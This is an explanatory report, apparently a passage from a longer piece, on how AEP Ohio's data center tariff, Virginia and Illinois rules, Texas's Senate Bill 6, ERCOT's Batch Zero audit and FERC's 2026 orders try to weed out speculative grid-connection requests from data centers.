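The tariff applies to data centers above 25 MW. Its minimum increases with size, reaching 72.5% at 50 MW and 85% at about 117 MW. AEP Ohio adds together the new projects of companies with common ownership, so a developer can't get the lower minimum by splitting a 300 MW campus into six 50 MW projects under different company names.

A contract lasts eight years plus a ramp-up period of up to four years while the data center fills up. The customer must reserve at least 50% of its final amount of power in the first year, then 65%, 80% and 90%, and the 85% minimum payment applies to each of those amounts. A 300 MW customer therefore pays for at least 127.5 MW in its first year. These minimums mainly affect developers that request too much power or request it too soon. If a campus will need only 30 MW at first, its owner would do better to reserve less and apply again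 when the campus expands.

The minimum transmission charges for 300 MW total about $224 million over a 12-year contract at the 2026 rate. Because the company that signs may own very little, AEP Ohio requires collateral for half that amount, about $112 million, as cash, a bank letter of credit or a guarantee from a financially strong parent company. The required collateral falls by one year's charges for each year the customer takes service and pays on time.

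A customer doesn't have to post collateral if it has high credit ratings and more than ten times the required amount in cash, or about $1.1 billion in this case. The collateral is a serious obstacle for a land speculator or a developer still looking for investors. Hyperscalers can probably avoid it, but they still owe the minimum charges.

A customer can end its contract after five years at full capacity if it pays an exit fee equal to three more years of minimum charges, about $62 million for 300 MW. The four-year ramp-up, five years at full capacity and three years of fees add up to 12 years, the length of the full contract, so the exit fee gives the customer no discount. This makes duplicate requests expensive, because a developer that signed contracts at five sites couldn't cheaply abandon four of them.

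If the customer never starts drawing power, AEP Ohio bills it on its contracted capacity for the whole initial term unless the two agree otherwise. A separate letter of agreement covers the local construction. According to AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*, a web page for developers, the customer must repay the full cost of that construction if it cancels the project or delays it by more than 12 months.

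The customer can ask AEP Ohio to transfer up to a quarter of its reserved power (75 MW for a 300 MW customer) to another data center, which reduces the customer's exit fee. Both companies must state in writing that no money changed hands except to cover the costs of the transfer, so a speculator can't reserve cheap power and resell it in pieces. The rule doesn't address selling a whole project, including its land, at a profit.

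### Five sites under these terms

In the earlier example of a developer with five possible sites, a $15 million deposit stopped working when a connection was worth $500 million. AEP Ohio's terms are strict enough to change that result. At a site with a 10% chance of success, the expected gain is still $50 million, but a developer that would forfeit $112 million in collateral has an expected loss of about $101 million. It would need at least an 18% chance of success to justify signing. A hyperscaler that posted no collateral but owed the full $224 million would need about 31%. (These figures ignore construction costs and the fact that the charges fall due over many years.)

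The developer doesn't face this choice when it first applies, though. AEP Ohio charges $10,000 to $100,000 for a study, depending on size, then gives the developer 60 days to sign and another 30 to post collateral. For $500,000 and control of the land, a developer could keep five 300 MW requests open until the studies were finished. The tariff therefore allows duplicate requests into the queue but forces the developer to choose before the utility starts to build.

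### The pause in central Ohio

AEP Ohio stopped signing agreements with new data centers in central Ohio in March 2023. It had already signed enough to more than double the area's demand by 2030, according to the Ohio commission's order on the tariff, which Walmart (2025) filed as evidence in a Florida rate case. The area imports its power over long-distance lines. AEP Ohio's engineers estimated that once demand reached 10,000 MW, another 1,500 MW might require a large new line and another 4,500 MW would require three.

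During the pause, developers could join a queue without signing anything. By the time AEP Ohio applied for a new tariff in May 2024, more than 50 customers had requested over 30,000 MW for about 90 sites.

AEP Ohio first proposed a minimum bill of 90%. After a month of negotiations, the parties filed two rival settlements in October 2024. According to the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO, 2025), Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, signed one. AEP Ohio, the commission's staff, Walmart and the state's advocate for household customers signed the other.

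| Term | Technology companies' version | AEP Ohio's version |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Any customer above 50 MW, if AEP Ohio proves that the grid is short of capacity there | Data centers above 25 MW |
| Reserved power in years 1 to 4 | 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% | 50%, 65%, 80%, 90% |
| Highest minimum bill | 75% to 85%, lower for longer contracts | 85% |
| Length after ramp-up | 8, 10 or 12 years | 8 years |
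| Early exit | After 5 years with a one-year fee, or after 7 or 9 years with no fee | After ramp-up plus 5 years, with a three-year fee |
| Power the customer can transfer | 50% | 25% |
| Study fee | $10,000 | $10,000 to $100,000 |

The technology companies accepted an 85% minimum for the shortest contract and differed from AEP Ohio mainly in making contracts much easier to leave. Under the companies' ten-year option, a 300 MW customer that left after seven years would have paid roughly $105 million in minimum charges at the 2026 rate, less than half of what it would owe under AEP Ohio's version. *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026), by the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, which represents households, argues that the companies' version would have shifted more costs onto residential bills.

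### Objections and answers

The commission voted 5–0 on 9 July 2025 to adopt AEP Ohio's version, according to its minutes (PUCO, 2025), and told the utility to end the pause as soon as possible.

The technology companies had objected that the tariff singled out one industry, and that a 300 MW factory should face the same terms as a 300 MW data center if it requires the same new line. AEP Ohio replied that data centers were causing the growth, and that strict terms for every large customer could drive away manufacturers, which create more jobs. The commission sided with the utility. In a passage quoted by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), it found that "data centers bring with them systematic, data center industry-wide risks" that other customers don't. This distinction is reasonable if an AI downturn would make many data centers cut back at once, while factories in different industries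 would be less likely to shrink together.

The parties also disagreed about how much protection other customers needed. Kevin Higgins, a witness for the Data Center Coalition, calculated that 6,407 MW of new data centers with a 60% minimum would pay about $2.1 billion over eight years, in present value. A new transmission line would cost customers about $1.2 billion over 40 years, so even the old minimum seemed sufficient. AEP Ohio pointed out that Higgins had assumed one line, while the company's engineers thought three might be needed. If each cost the same, the data centers' payments would cover 58% of the $3.6 billion total. Higgins agreed that three lines would change his result.

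Even under AEP Ohio's version, a data center can leave without an exit fee after at most 12 years, but customers pay for a transmission line over several decades. Walmart raised a similar objection to the technology companies' version, which let data centers leave sooner.

The companies wanted to exempt customers from posting collateral if they were below 75 MW or had either a strong credit rating or plenty of cash. The commission made only a minor change to AEP Ohio's collateral proposal, according to the law firm Vorys. The current tariff requires both the rating and the cash for an exemption. However, AEP Ohio will count the finances of a sponsor that signs the contract alongside the developer, which should help new companies with wealthy backers.

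*Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026), from the Buckeye Institute, a think tank, warns that the tariff's terms could drive data centers to other states. That is plausible for developers with a choice of sites, but the 10.4 GW project that greatly increased AEP's contracted total in October 2026 is in Ohio.

Manufacturers' objections are more surprising, since the tariff is supposed to protect them from data centers' costs. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association argues in *PUCO Approves Data Center Tariff, Opens Door to Discriminatory Tariffs* (2025) that the decision lacked evidence and could lead to similar terms for other heavy power users. The association also contends that the minimums mainly help the utility. In *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025), it notes that AEP attributed some of its revenue growth to contractual minimums, and that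 its own expert had warned of several billion dollars in new costs for customers. The settlement does limit what AEP Ohio can keep. Within six months of collecting an exit fee or a customer's collateral, the utility must propose a way to return the money to its customers.

### From 30 GW to 5.6 GW

Requests fell sharply once the tariff took effect, but published figures for the drop measure different things. The second figure below comes from AEP Ohio's *DCT Load Study Letter* (2025). The third comes from a letter to the commission, as reported in New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks further*.

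| Date | What AEP Ohio counted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Requests in the queue, about 90 sites, no signed agreements | More than 30,000 MW |
| September 2025 | Requests for a paid study, 36 sites | 13,023 MW |
| February 2026 | Signed electric service agreements | 5,642 MW |

Each step cut the total by about 57%, and the two together cut it by 81%. These figures exclude data centers that had signed agreements before the tariff.

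The comparison is slightly uneven because the queue grew out of the pause in central Ohio, while the two later totals also include sites elsewhere. Central Ohio alone had 9,808 MW of paid study requests and 4,842 MW of signed agreements. If all 30,000 MW in the queue was in central Ohio, the drop from the queue to signed agreements there was about 84%.

Neither step matches the cut of nearly 30% in October 2025 that GlobeSt attributed to developers' weak finances. AEP Ohio says developers lost their places if they didn't pay for a study by 8 September or didn't sign a contract within 60 days of receiving it. The utility's figures are better evidence because it specified what it counted and when.

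### How much of the drop the tariff explains

AEP Ohio attributes the drop to the tariff. The utility said in a statement quoted in the Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026) that speculative projects did not sign once they had to commit money. Zach Miller, who oversees data center connections at AEP Ohio, said in E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* that the rules separate real projects from "tire kickers".

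Price alone hardly explains why developers dropped out at the first step. They had to control their land and pay no more than $100,000, which is little for a chance at a valuable connection. But they already knew the terms of the contract that would follow, so many probably saw no point in paying for a study. Others may have given up during the pause of more than two years, or built somewhere else.

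The second step is also hard to interpret, because developers learned their connection dates shortly before they had to sign. AEP Ohio's study found that none of the 36 projects could have power before late 2031, when the utility expected a new line from Indiana to be ready. Projects at the back of the queue would wait until about 2033. A company with land, money and a tenant might well refuse to sign a 12-year contract for power that was six years away. The drop is strong evidence that the 30 GW was inflated, but it doesn't establish that all of the missing 24 GW was speculative.

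Critics instead conclude that AEP Ohio's original projections were too high, according to WOWO's *Data Center Energy Demand Dispute Heads to Ohio Supreme Court*. For comparison, peak demand from all of the utility's Ohio customers has been 8,000 to 10,500 MW in recent years.

The tariff may also have increased how much each remaining request added to AEP's demand forecast. In an earlier document for PJM, AEP described how it estimated demand from customers that had not yet signed. It counted only those that controlled their land and were ready to sign, then multiplied their requests by the minimum bill percentage, which was 60% in Ohio and Indiana at the time. By that method, a 300 MW request adds 180 MW to the forecast with a 60% minimum and 255 MW with an 85% minimum.

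In February 2026 the Ohio Manufacturers' Association claimed that AEP Ohio's 13 GW forecast was still at least 3.3 GW too high, according to Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast*. That figure may come from the difference between counting 13 GW at 85% and at 60%, which is about 3.3 GW. A minimum bill guarantees that the utility gets paid for 255 MW even if the data center uses less, so a forecast that treats the billed amount as actual use can raise costs for everyone else.

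### Virginia's separate minimums

Dominion owns power plants as well as wires, so its new rate class for large customers, GS-5, has two minimum charges. According to *Data Centers and Large-Scale Electric Growth*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, customers of 25 MW or more must pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve and at least 60% of the generation capacity. The contract lasts 14 years, including an optional ramp-up of up to four years.

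If the data center in the earlier example were in Virginia, Dominion would bill it for 255 MW of wires and 180 MW of generation while it used 100 MW. The lower minimum for generation makes some sense, because a power plant can serve other customers more easily than a substation built for one campus can.

A group of data center operators argued that these terms put too much risk on new customers and could discourage investment. The group proposed minimums of 75% for wires and 50% for generation, which would have reduced the billed amounts to 225 MW and 150 MW. State regulators approved the rate class in November 2025, but it is not due to take effect until early 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how it will affect requests.

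GS-5 also defines its customers differently. According to EPRI, Dominion proposed that the class cover large customers with a load factor (average use as a share of peak use) of 75%. Data centers have high load factors because they run day and night, so the rule would apply mostly to them without naming them. This makes it less open to the complaint that it discriminates against one industry.

Ohio has dealt with the cost of generation separately, since AEP Ohio buys power only for customers that haven't chosen another supplier. Under an August 2026 order from PUCO, a large data center that wants this default supply must give 180 days' notice and pay for a separate power purchase, so that its costs don't affect the default price for others.

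### A dollar guarantee in Illinois

In northern Illinois, ComEd's transmission security agreements rely on a revenue guarantee, which averages roughly $31,000 per megawatt per year across the first eight agreements. AEP Ohio's minimum averages about $62,000 per megawatt per year over a 12-year contract. A developer would therefore put about half as much money at risk in Illinois for each megawatt it reserved. Part of the gap may come from differences in what the two utilities charge for transmission, so ComEd's lower figure doesn't necessarily mean its agreements offer weaker protection.

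The number of large-load tariffs nationwide is uncertain. As long as their terms differ this much, a developer that wants to keep several options open has a reason to file its least certain requests where withdrawing them costs least.

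## How is Texas checking requests worth five times its peak demand?

In Ohio, Virginia and Illinois, utilities proposed their own terms for large customers. Texas relies more on statewide rules, and ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, decides which projects to study and when they can switch on. Federal orders on large loads do not cover ERCOT. In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered a check of the data centers seeking to connect before any more could go ahead.

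ERCOT's large-load queue grew from about 226 GW in late 2025 to more than 410 GW in April 2026. In June, ERCOT was tracking more than 438 GW, nearly 89% of it from data centers. By 3 August the total was about 474 GW, roughly 90% from data centers, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026).

ERCOT's demand reached a record 91.1 GW on 22 July 2026, 6% above the previous record of 85.5 GW from August 2023, according to EIA (2026), the federal energy statistics agency. The queue of requests is about 5.2 times that record.

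New demand is also arriving much more slowly than new requests. Axios' *Texas grid braces for record summer demand* (2026) reported in June that ERCOT expected data centers and other large users, apart from cryptocurrency miners, to add 1,730 MW through September. Between April and August, the queue of requests grew by about that much every three days.

### What Senate Bill 6 requires

Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in June 2025, when the queue was much smaller. The law applies to loads of 75 MW or more. A developer must show site control, pay a study fee of at least $100,000 and disclose any similar request it has made elsewhere in the state. It must also tell ERCOT about backup generators at the site, and it may have to cut its power use in a grid emergency, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026).

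The fee is unlikely to deter many developers, since in the earlier example it was worth filing requests at all five sites at that price. The disclosure rule could help ERCOT find duplicate requests within Texas, but a developer choosing between Texas and Ohio doesn't have to disclose the Ohio site.

The emergency rule protects the grid from large loads that do get built. ERCOT (2026) reported in its June newsletter that it was building a system to manage power cuts under the rule. It also announced that the Public Utility Commission of Texas had approved a standard requiring large loads to stay connected through grid disturbances. The standard addresses sudden drops in demand like the one in northern Virginia in 2024.

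Senate Bill 6 also covers data centers that move in beside existing power plants. If the plant was there before September 2025, ERCOT must still be able to use it to supply other customers in an emergency, ERCOT's chief executive told state lawmakers in *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026). The restriction doesn't apply to a new plant that opens with a data center beside it, so developers have a reason to add generation instead of taking over existing plants.

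The law left many details to the Texas commission, and developers filed requests before it settled them. In April 2026, ten months after the law passed, the commission's standards for connecting large loads were still a proposal. ERCOT (2026) planned to use the proposed standards anyway to decide which projects it would study first. By July, ERCOT's *Batch Zero Interconnection Study Scope* (2026) cited commission rule 25.194 as the basis for estimating how much financial security each developer would owe. The citation suggests the standards had advanced but doesn't establish that they were final.

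Shortly before the commission approved ERCOT's new study process, ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* reported that a company still only had to fill out an information form to join the queue. The queue's growth since June 2025 is therefore weak evidence about whether the law works, because developers could file most of those requests without meeting its main requirements.

Individual utilities can ask for more. AEP Texas, a sister company of AEP Ohio, requires developers to prove they can pay, provide construction money up front, show they control the site and disclose overlapping requests, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. The utility's active pipeline in ERCOT included 78 data center requests totaling 52 GW. The same article cites 41 GW of contracted load, equal to 45% of the state's record peak. Signed contracts alone can therefore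 far exceed what the grid could soon serve.

### Why ERCOT stopped studying projects one at a time

ERCOT used to study each large load separately. That works if requests are rare, but the results quickly become unreliable if several projects would use the same spare capacity.

Suppose part of the grid can carry another 400 MW, and two developers each want 300 MW there. Both projects appear to fit if engineers study each one alone, but the second needs a new line if they assume the first will open. If the first developer then withdraws, the second project no longer needs the line and its study is out of date. A speculative request can therefore make a real project look more expensive or slower to connect than it is.

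ERCOT received 225 new large-load requests in 2025, according to Energy Central's *As data centers jostle to get on Texas' grid*, a summary of a Texas Tribune article. In response, ERCOT designed Batch Zero, a one-time study of many projects together. Later projects will go into later batches.

Studying projects together also lets ERCOT offer a developer part of the power it requests. In an example from Energy Central, a developer asks for 500 MW by 2028, and ERCOT might offer 100 MW at first and the rest after the utility upgrades its transmission lines. In the illustrative case above, ERCOT could offer each developer 200 MW until a new line is ready, instead of giving one everything it asked for and making the other wait.

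For each project that needs an allocation, the study will set a number of megawatts for every year from 2028 to 2032. It will also identify the transmission upgrades the grid needs and estimate how much security the developer must provide for them. Developers will then decide whether to commit. An April version of the rules gave them about 30 days after the study came out to sign an interconnection agreement. Oncor, the utility that serves the Dallas area, said that might be too short and asked for 60.

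The data center industry agreed that ERCOT needed to study projects in batches but disagreed with regulators about how to do it, according to Inside Climate News' *Texas to Study ‘Batch Zero’ of Data Centers by Late Summer*. ERCOT's board adopted the rules on 2 June 2026, after an industry committee unanimously recommended them, and the Texas commission approved them on 18 June. Developers then had about three weeks, until 10 July, to submit their technical data. Drafts had circulated for months, but a developer that waited for the final rules had little time to produce a computer model of its data center.

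### Who qualified for Batch Zero

ERCOT sorts large loads into three classes:

- **Base load** is a project that ERCOT considers sufficiently studied already. Many of these finished an earlier interconnection study or were part of an approved transmission plan, according to ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026).
- **Studied load** is a project that is advanced enough to enter Batch Zero but still needs a study to determine how much power it can have each year.
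- **Excluded load** has to wait for a later batch.

Vegas gave lawmakers a preliminary count as of 28 July. The average sizes below are each group's capacity divided by its number of projects.

| Preliminary status | Projects | Capacity | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible as base load | 150 | 65 GW | 433 MW |
| Eligible, class not yet decided | 49 | 25 GW | 510 MW |
| Eligible as studied load | 127 | 114 GW | 898 MW |
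| Excluded, no computer model submitted | 47 | 20 GW | 426 MW |
| Excluded, no qualifying study | 315 | 274 GW | 870 MW |

The five groups total 498 GW, 24 GW more than the figure in the governor's order. Some of the difference may be because the base-load class can include sites that already draw power. The number of projects is less certain, because Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reported that 1,800 were waiting for a grid connection, while Vegas's count was 688. The two presumably define a project differently.

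ERCOT's entry requirements excluded 294 GW, or 59% of the capacity, before the governor ordered any audit. Some of that capacity may come from real projects. Most of the excluded projects had no qualifying study, and a hyperscaler that chose its site in spring 2026 might not have had time to get one. Excluded projects stay in the queue and can try again in a later batch.

The 47 projects without a model are somewhat more likely to be speculative, because their developers had a qualifying study but didn't submit the data needed to keep their place. Some may have lost interest, but the modeling was difficult even for developers that met the deadline. By late August, ERCOT had reviewed 290 models and found only about 18% acceptable at first, according to its *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026). Developers got 24 days to fix any problems.

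Forty-one developers asked for exceptions to the entry rules. ERCOT said it did not plan to advance 27 of the requests, including 21 from projects without a qualifying study and one from a developer that wanted to avoid posting any financial security. It was willing to consider 11 others, nine of which concerned the deadline for providing security. (ERCOT's categories account for only 38 of the 41.)

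The roughly 205 GW that remained eligible is still more than twice the record peak, so even if ERCOT found half of it speculative, the rest would exceed that peak. A project can therefore prove it is real and still have to wait years for the full amount it requested.

### What the governor ordered

Abbott's order followed two months of pressure on the industry. In June he told regulators that data centers should pay the full cost of the power lines, substations and upgrades they need. On 17 July the commission's chair, Thomas Gleeson, replied with a list of what the commission had done under its existing powers and said it would need new legislation to regulate the industry more fully.

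On 3 August Abbott directed the commission and ERCOT to complete a "comprehensive verification and audit" before more data centers advanced. They must refuse to connect any project that doesn't meet state requirements. Abbott also complained in his letter that some data centers had not complied with a commission survey of their water and power use, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026).

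ERCOT stopped work on Batch Zero the same day. It had planned to tell developers on 7 August which class their projects were in. ERCOT also paused final approvals for large data centers that were ready to switch on.

The order was unclear about how many projects it covered. Cobler's *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them* (2026) described an audit of every data center with a request to connect to the grid. Jones Day's *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026) pointed out that Abbott had not specified whether the audit covered the whole queue or only Batch Zero, or whether a project could proceed as soon as it passed.

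ERCOT chose the narrower reading. It is checking the eligibility of 250 to 300 projects that have asked for roughly 200 GW in total, according to Pillsbury (2026). That leaves out more than half of the 474 GW in the order, so the audit won't establish how much of the whole queue is real. The omission matters less because projects outside Batch Zero can't connect until ERCOT has studied them in a later batch.

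ERCOT would have done much of this checking anyway, because the Batch Zero rules already required it to verify developers' statements. Gibson Dunn reported that ERCOT had planned to do so after classifying the projects and before finishing the study. Abbott's order put the verification first, stopped new data centers from switching on in the meantime, and added questions about their effects on the public.

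ERCOT has split the work into two reviews. The eligibility check tests whether a project is as advanced as its developer claimed, and the community impact review covers water, public money and neighbors.

### How ERCOT checks whether a project is real

To enter Batch Zero, developers could support many of their claims with an attestation, a signed declaration that the claim was true. ERCOT can now ask for the documents behind those declarations. The table shows the main examples from ERCOT's August presentation, though each project's requirements depend on how it qualified.

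| What the developer claims | What it provided at first | What ERCOT can ask for now |
|---|---|---|
| It controls the land | A deed, lease, purchase agreement or option | A site design |
| It has arranged for equipment that takes at least 18 months to arrive | Signed declaration | Purchase orders and delivery schedules |
| Someone will use the power | Signed declaration | A binding contract with the user, or proof that the developer will use the power itself |
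| It has the site approvals it needs | Signed declaration | Permits, orders or resolutions |
| It has hired builders | Signed declaration | Contracts with the general contractor and the substation contractor |
| It has posted financial security | Confirmation from the utility | A letter of credit, bank statement or interconnection agreement |
| It has disclosed similar requests | The disclosure itself | No further examples listed |

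The contract with a user is the hardest of these for a land speculator to provide. A letter of intent from a technology company probably wouldn't be enough.

Land is easier to prove, because ERCOT accepts an option to buy. But ERCOT can also inspect the sites of projects that want power before April 2027. An inspector can see whether a building due to open in a few months exists, and a building is harder to fake than any document on the list.

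ERCOT's check for duplicate requests is its weakest. It asks developers about "substantially similar" requests but lists no additional evidence they might have to provide. However, it can compare requests from utilities across most of Texas, which a single utility can't do. It also requires some developers to submit a form about their affiliates and can ask for organizational charts and ownership records. These could show that five companies with different names belong to the same developer, but they won't show the developer's requests in other states unless it volunteers that information.

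ERCOT sends its questions through the local utilities. If an answer doesn't match what a developer declared earlier, ERCOT must give the developer a reasonable chance to explain. A project loses its place in Batch Zero if its developer gave materially false information or doesn't respond.

Losing that place may not be permanent. ERCOT said in a September notice that projects that failed to resubmit required eligibility documents could not connect until it studied them in a future process. If it treats other disqualified projects the same way, a developer caught exaggerating might lose a year or more but could apply again. That delay would hurt a company with a tenant waiting much more than a land speculator with nothing under construction.

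### Water, tax breaks and neighbors

The community impact review covers data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 25 MW or more that have not yet switched on. ERCOT planned to survey more than 400 of them (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*), including the large data centers in Batch Zero and medium-sized projects between 25 and 75 MW. In April, ERCOT knew of 157 medium-sized projects, with a total demand of 8,766 MW.

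Abbott asked for information on five subjects:

- tax breaks, grants and other public money that the project receives or expects
- how much power it will use and how much it will generate itself
- how much water it will use, where the water will come from and how the site will cool its computers
- what it will do about noise, light, traffic and other effects on neighbors
- who owns and controls it

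Most of these questions have little to do with whether a project is real. A data center with land, money and a tenant could still use a lot of scarce water, and a speculator could easily promise efficient cooling for a data center it never intends to build. Someone who wants fewer data centers near homes might object more to the first project, but only the second inflates ERCOT's forecast.

Two of the subjects overlap with the eligibility check. Ownership records could reveal duplicate requests, and a developer's estimate of its peak power use could show that the developer requested more than it needs. If a developer requested 300 MW but expects to use at most 200 MW, ERCOT would have grounds to question the other 100 MW.

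ERCOT's plan disqualifies a project that ignores the eligibility questions. If a project ignores the community review, the only consequence in the plan is that a confidential version of the report will identify it. The commission could still impose a harsher penalty, because Abbott's order bars projects that fail to comply from connecting. But ERCOT has not set a limit on water use or tax breaks that a project must meet to pass.

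Medium-sized projects face only the community questions. ERCOT isn't checking whether they are real, and they can still connect through their local utilities. A developer could in principle avoid the stricter process by asking for 74 MW, but that would do little for a campus that needs 300 MW.

### What the order has delayed

The pause mainly affects large data centers that are nearly finished. In August, 17 large loads needed only ERCOT's final approval to switch on. Their combined demand would reach about 6.6 GW over five years. Chad Seely, ERCOT's general counsel, told the commission that they had passed every ERCOT gate "except for that last gate," according to Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026).

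These projects are among the least likely in the queue to be speculative, so holding them back while ERCOT checks earlier-stage projects is a drawback, though much of the 6.6 GW of demand would not have started immediately. For projects due to switch on in the first half of 2027, the commission reduced the delay by letting ERCOT include them in grid stability studies before it had finished verifying them.

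On 6 August, two weeks before ERCOT set a December target for the audit, BloombergNEF estimated that the order could delay 49.8 GW of data center load and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). The 49.8 GW is more than seven times the load that was ready to switch on, so it must include many projects at earlier stages.

Gibson Dunn says the order isn't a moratorium on data center development. A developer can keep building during the audit, but it risks finishing before it has permission to use the grid. TechSpot reported that factories and other large loads that aren't data centers or cryptocurrency mines can still get ERCOT's approval, and that data centers that make all their own power don't need it.

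Texas's agriculture commissioner, Sid Miller, criticized the order as "all hat and no cattle" and asked for laws instead. State representative Gina Hinojosa, who was running against Abbott for governor, said he had spent months promoting Texas to the same industry. Under ERCOT's timetable, no large data center would get approval until after the November election, but that alone doesn't show that politics determined the schedule. Four months is fairly quick for checking up to 300 projects, given that developers can dispute or correct ERCOT's findings.

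### What has happened since

The commission unanimously approved ERCOT's revised deadlines on 20 August. On 3 September ERCOT told utilities how it had provisionally classified their projects (*Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers*, 2026). Accepted projects still had to meet conditions such as passing verification or fixing their computer models. Developers could dispute an exclusion or a downgrade from base load to studied load.

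ERCOT released its community impact questions on 18 September (Weber, 2026, *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking*). It set aside October and November for follow-up questions and corrections. Its reports on eligibility and community impact are both due on 10 December, a week before the commission meets to discuss them.

On 7 December, The Dallas Focal's *ERCOT to Release Audit on AI Data Centers' Impact* (2026) reported that ERCOT would release the audit that week. ERCOT had therefore not yet published how many projects failed verification, how many gave false information or how many gigawatts it had removed. The 294 GW of projects that missed the entry requirements in July can't be used in place of those figures, because those projects never reached verification.

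**The reported permit freeze.** The official documents describe a pause, beginning on 3 August, in ERCOT's approvals for data centers to switch on. Some reports describe it as a freeze on new data center permits in October. ERCOT doesn't issue building permits, and the governor's order doesn't stop cities or counties from granting them. The confusion may come from headlines such as DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*, which used "permits" for the August order. ERCOT's schedule for October included more questions for developers but no new freeze.

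The audit has also delayed ERCOT's long-term load forecast, which ERCOT had expected to finish in mid-August. ERCOT wants to wait for the final list of base-load projects because it thinks a forecast based on verified projects will be more accurate. PJM similarly decided to separate firm projects from the rest. But if ERCOT verifies too many doubtful projects, the forecast will include their demand and make it seem more credible than before.

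Batch Zero will be late. A March draft set the release of results for 29 January 2027, according to *ERCOT's Proposed Batch Zero Process* on Mondaq, and the final rules moved the deadline to 9 April. In August, ERCOT did not formally ask for another extension, but Seely told the commission that the study would miss the April deadline and that ERCOT was still working out a new date.

The rules could change again before the study is finished. The Texas legislature convenes in January 2027, and the commission is expected to ask it for more authority over data centers. Abbott wants lawmakers to end the sales tax exemption for new data centers and require them to add generation to the grid, according to KTBB's *Abbott recommends sweeping data center regulation, including eliminating sales tax exemption* (2026). A developer that passes the audit in December may therefore have to decide whether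 to commit to a site before knowing how much power ERCOT will allocate or what the state will require in return.

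## What have federal regulators asked of grid operators?

Outside Texas, one utility's mistake about a data center can raise costs in other states, so the federal government has pressed grid operators to handle large loads more consistently. However, it can't set the terms on which a data center buys power.

### The Energy Department's proposal

On 23 October 2025 the US Department of Energy (DOE) used a rarely invoked power to direct FERC to start work on a rule for connecting large loads, according to the law firm Orrick's *FERC Grapples With Surging Reliability and Interconnection Demands From Data Centers* (2025). DOE wanted standard procedures and contracts, like those FERC already has for power plants. A developer would pay a study deposit, show that its project was ready and owe a penalty if it withdrew. The penalty targets duplicate requests most directly, because a developer would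 owe it at every site it abandoned.

DOE proposed a threshold of 20 MW. CSIS found that some commenters accepted that figure, while others wanted 50, 75 or 100 MW, or 200 to 300 MW. DOE also suggested studying a data center together with any new power plant near it, since the pair may need fewer new lines than either would alone.

DOE asked for a final decision by 30 April 2026. Two weeks before that date, FERC agreed that reform was urgent and said it would do more, but it didn't issue a rule.

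### Six orders instead of one rule

On 18 June 2026 FERC issued a separate order to each of the six grid operators it regulates. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) lists them as PJM, the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), the Midcontinent operator MISO, and the operators for California, New York and New England. Together they serve nearly two-thirds of US electricity demand, according to CSIS's *Large Load Reform*. According to RMI, FERC encouraged utilities in the rest of its territory to make similar changes but didn't order them to.

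Each grid operator has a tariff, the FERC-approved rates and rules for using the transmission network. FERC gave the operators and the utilities that own the lines 60 days to either explain why their tariffs were fair without clear provisions for large loads or say what they would change. They could request up to 90 more days if they were preparing proposals of their own. FERC also wanted a report within 30 days on how each region would have enough power plants for its new customers.

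*Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reported that FERC had stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted but had put grid operators on a "short leash". Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to find them (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

Separate orders let each region adapt the changes to its own market. They also allow fees and deadlines to differ between regions, as utilities' tariffs already do.

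### What a developer would have to submit

The order for PJM, FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), describes what the agency is considering. Its findings are preliminary, and PJM can propose alternatives.

FERC suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site that has a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts and connects to the transmission system at more than 69 kilovolts. It left out data centers that share a connection with a power plant because it was dealing with those in another case.

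FERC thinks PJM's tariff may need to include:

- a non-refundable application fee
- readiness requirements that get stricter at each stage of the study, such as project milestones or financial commitments
- disclosure of any substantially similar request pending for the same customer
- technical data on how the data center will use power

The disclosure requirement resembles one that ERCOT proposed for Batch Zero, which FERC cites as a precedent. The requirement could reveal duplicate requests across PJM's region that no single state would see, though PJM would still have to rely largely on developers' honesty.

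FERC didn't set the size of the fee or the financial commitments, and those amounts will largely determine whether the rules deter anyone. Its list doesn't mention withdrawal penalties either, although money that a developer forfeits by leaving would have the same effect. In *Commissioner Rosner's Remarks* (2026), David Rosner, another FERC member, encouraged grid operators to use objective tests such as site control in their load forecasts.

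Applicants could apply at any time of year, and a study would take no more than 60 to 90 days. The applicant would then get a list of the equipment needed and a non-binding estimate of its cost and construction time. Engineers would also have to consider whether technologies such as advanced conductors, or line limits that vary with the weather, could replace a conventional upgrade. Suppliers told FERC that these technologies can often add capacity within one to three years.

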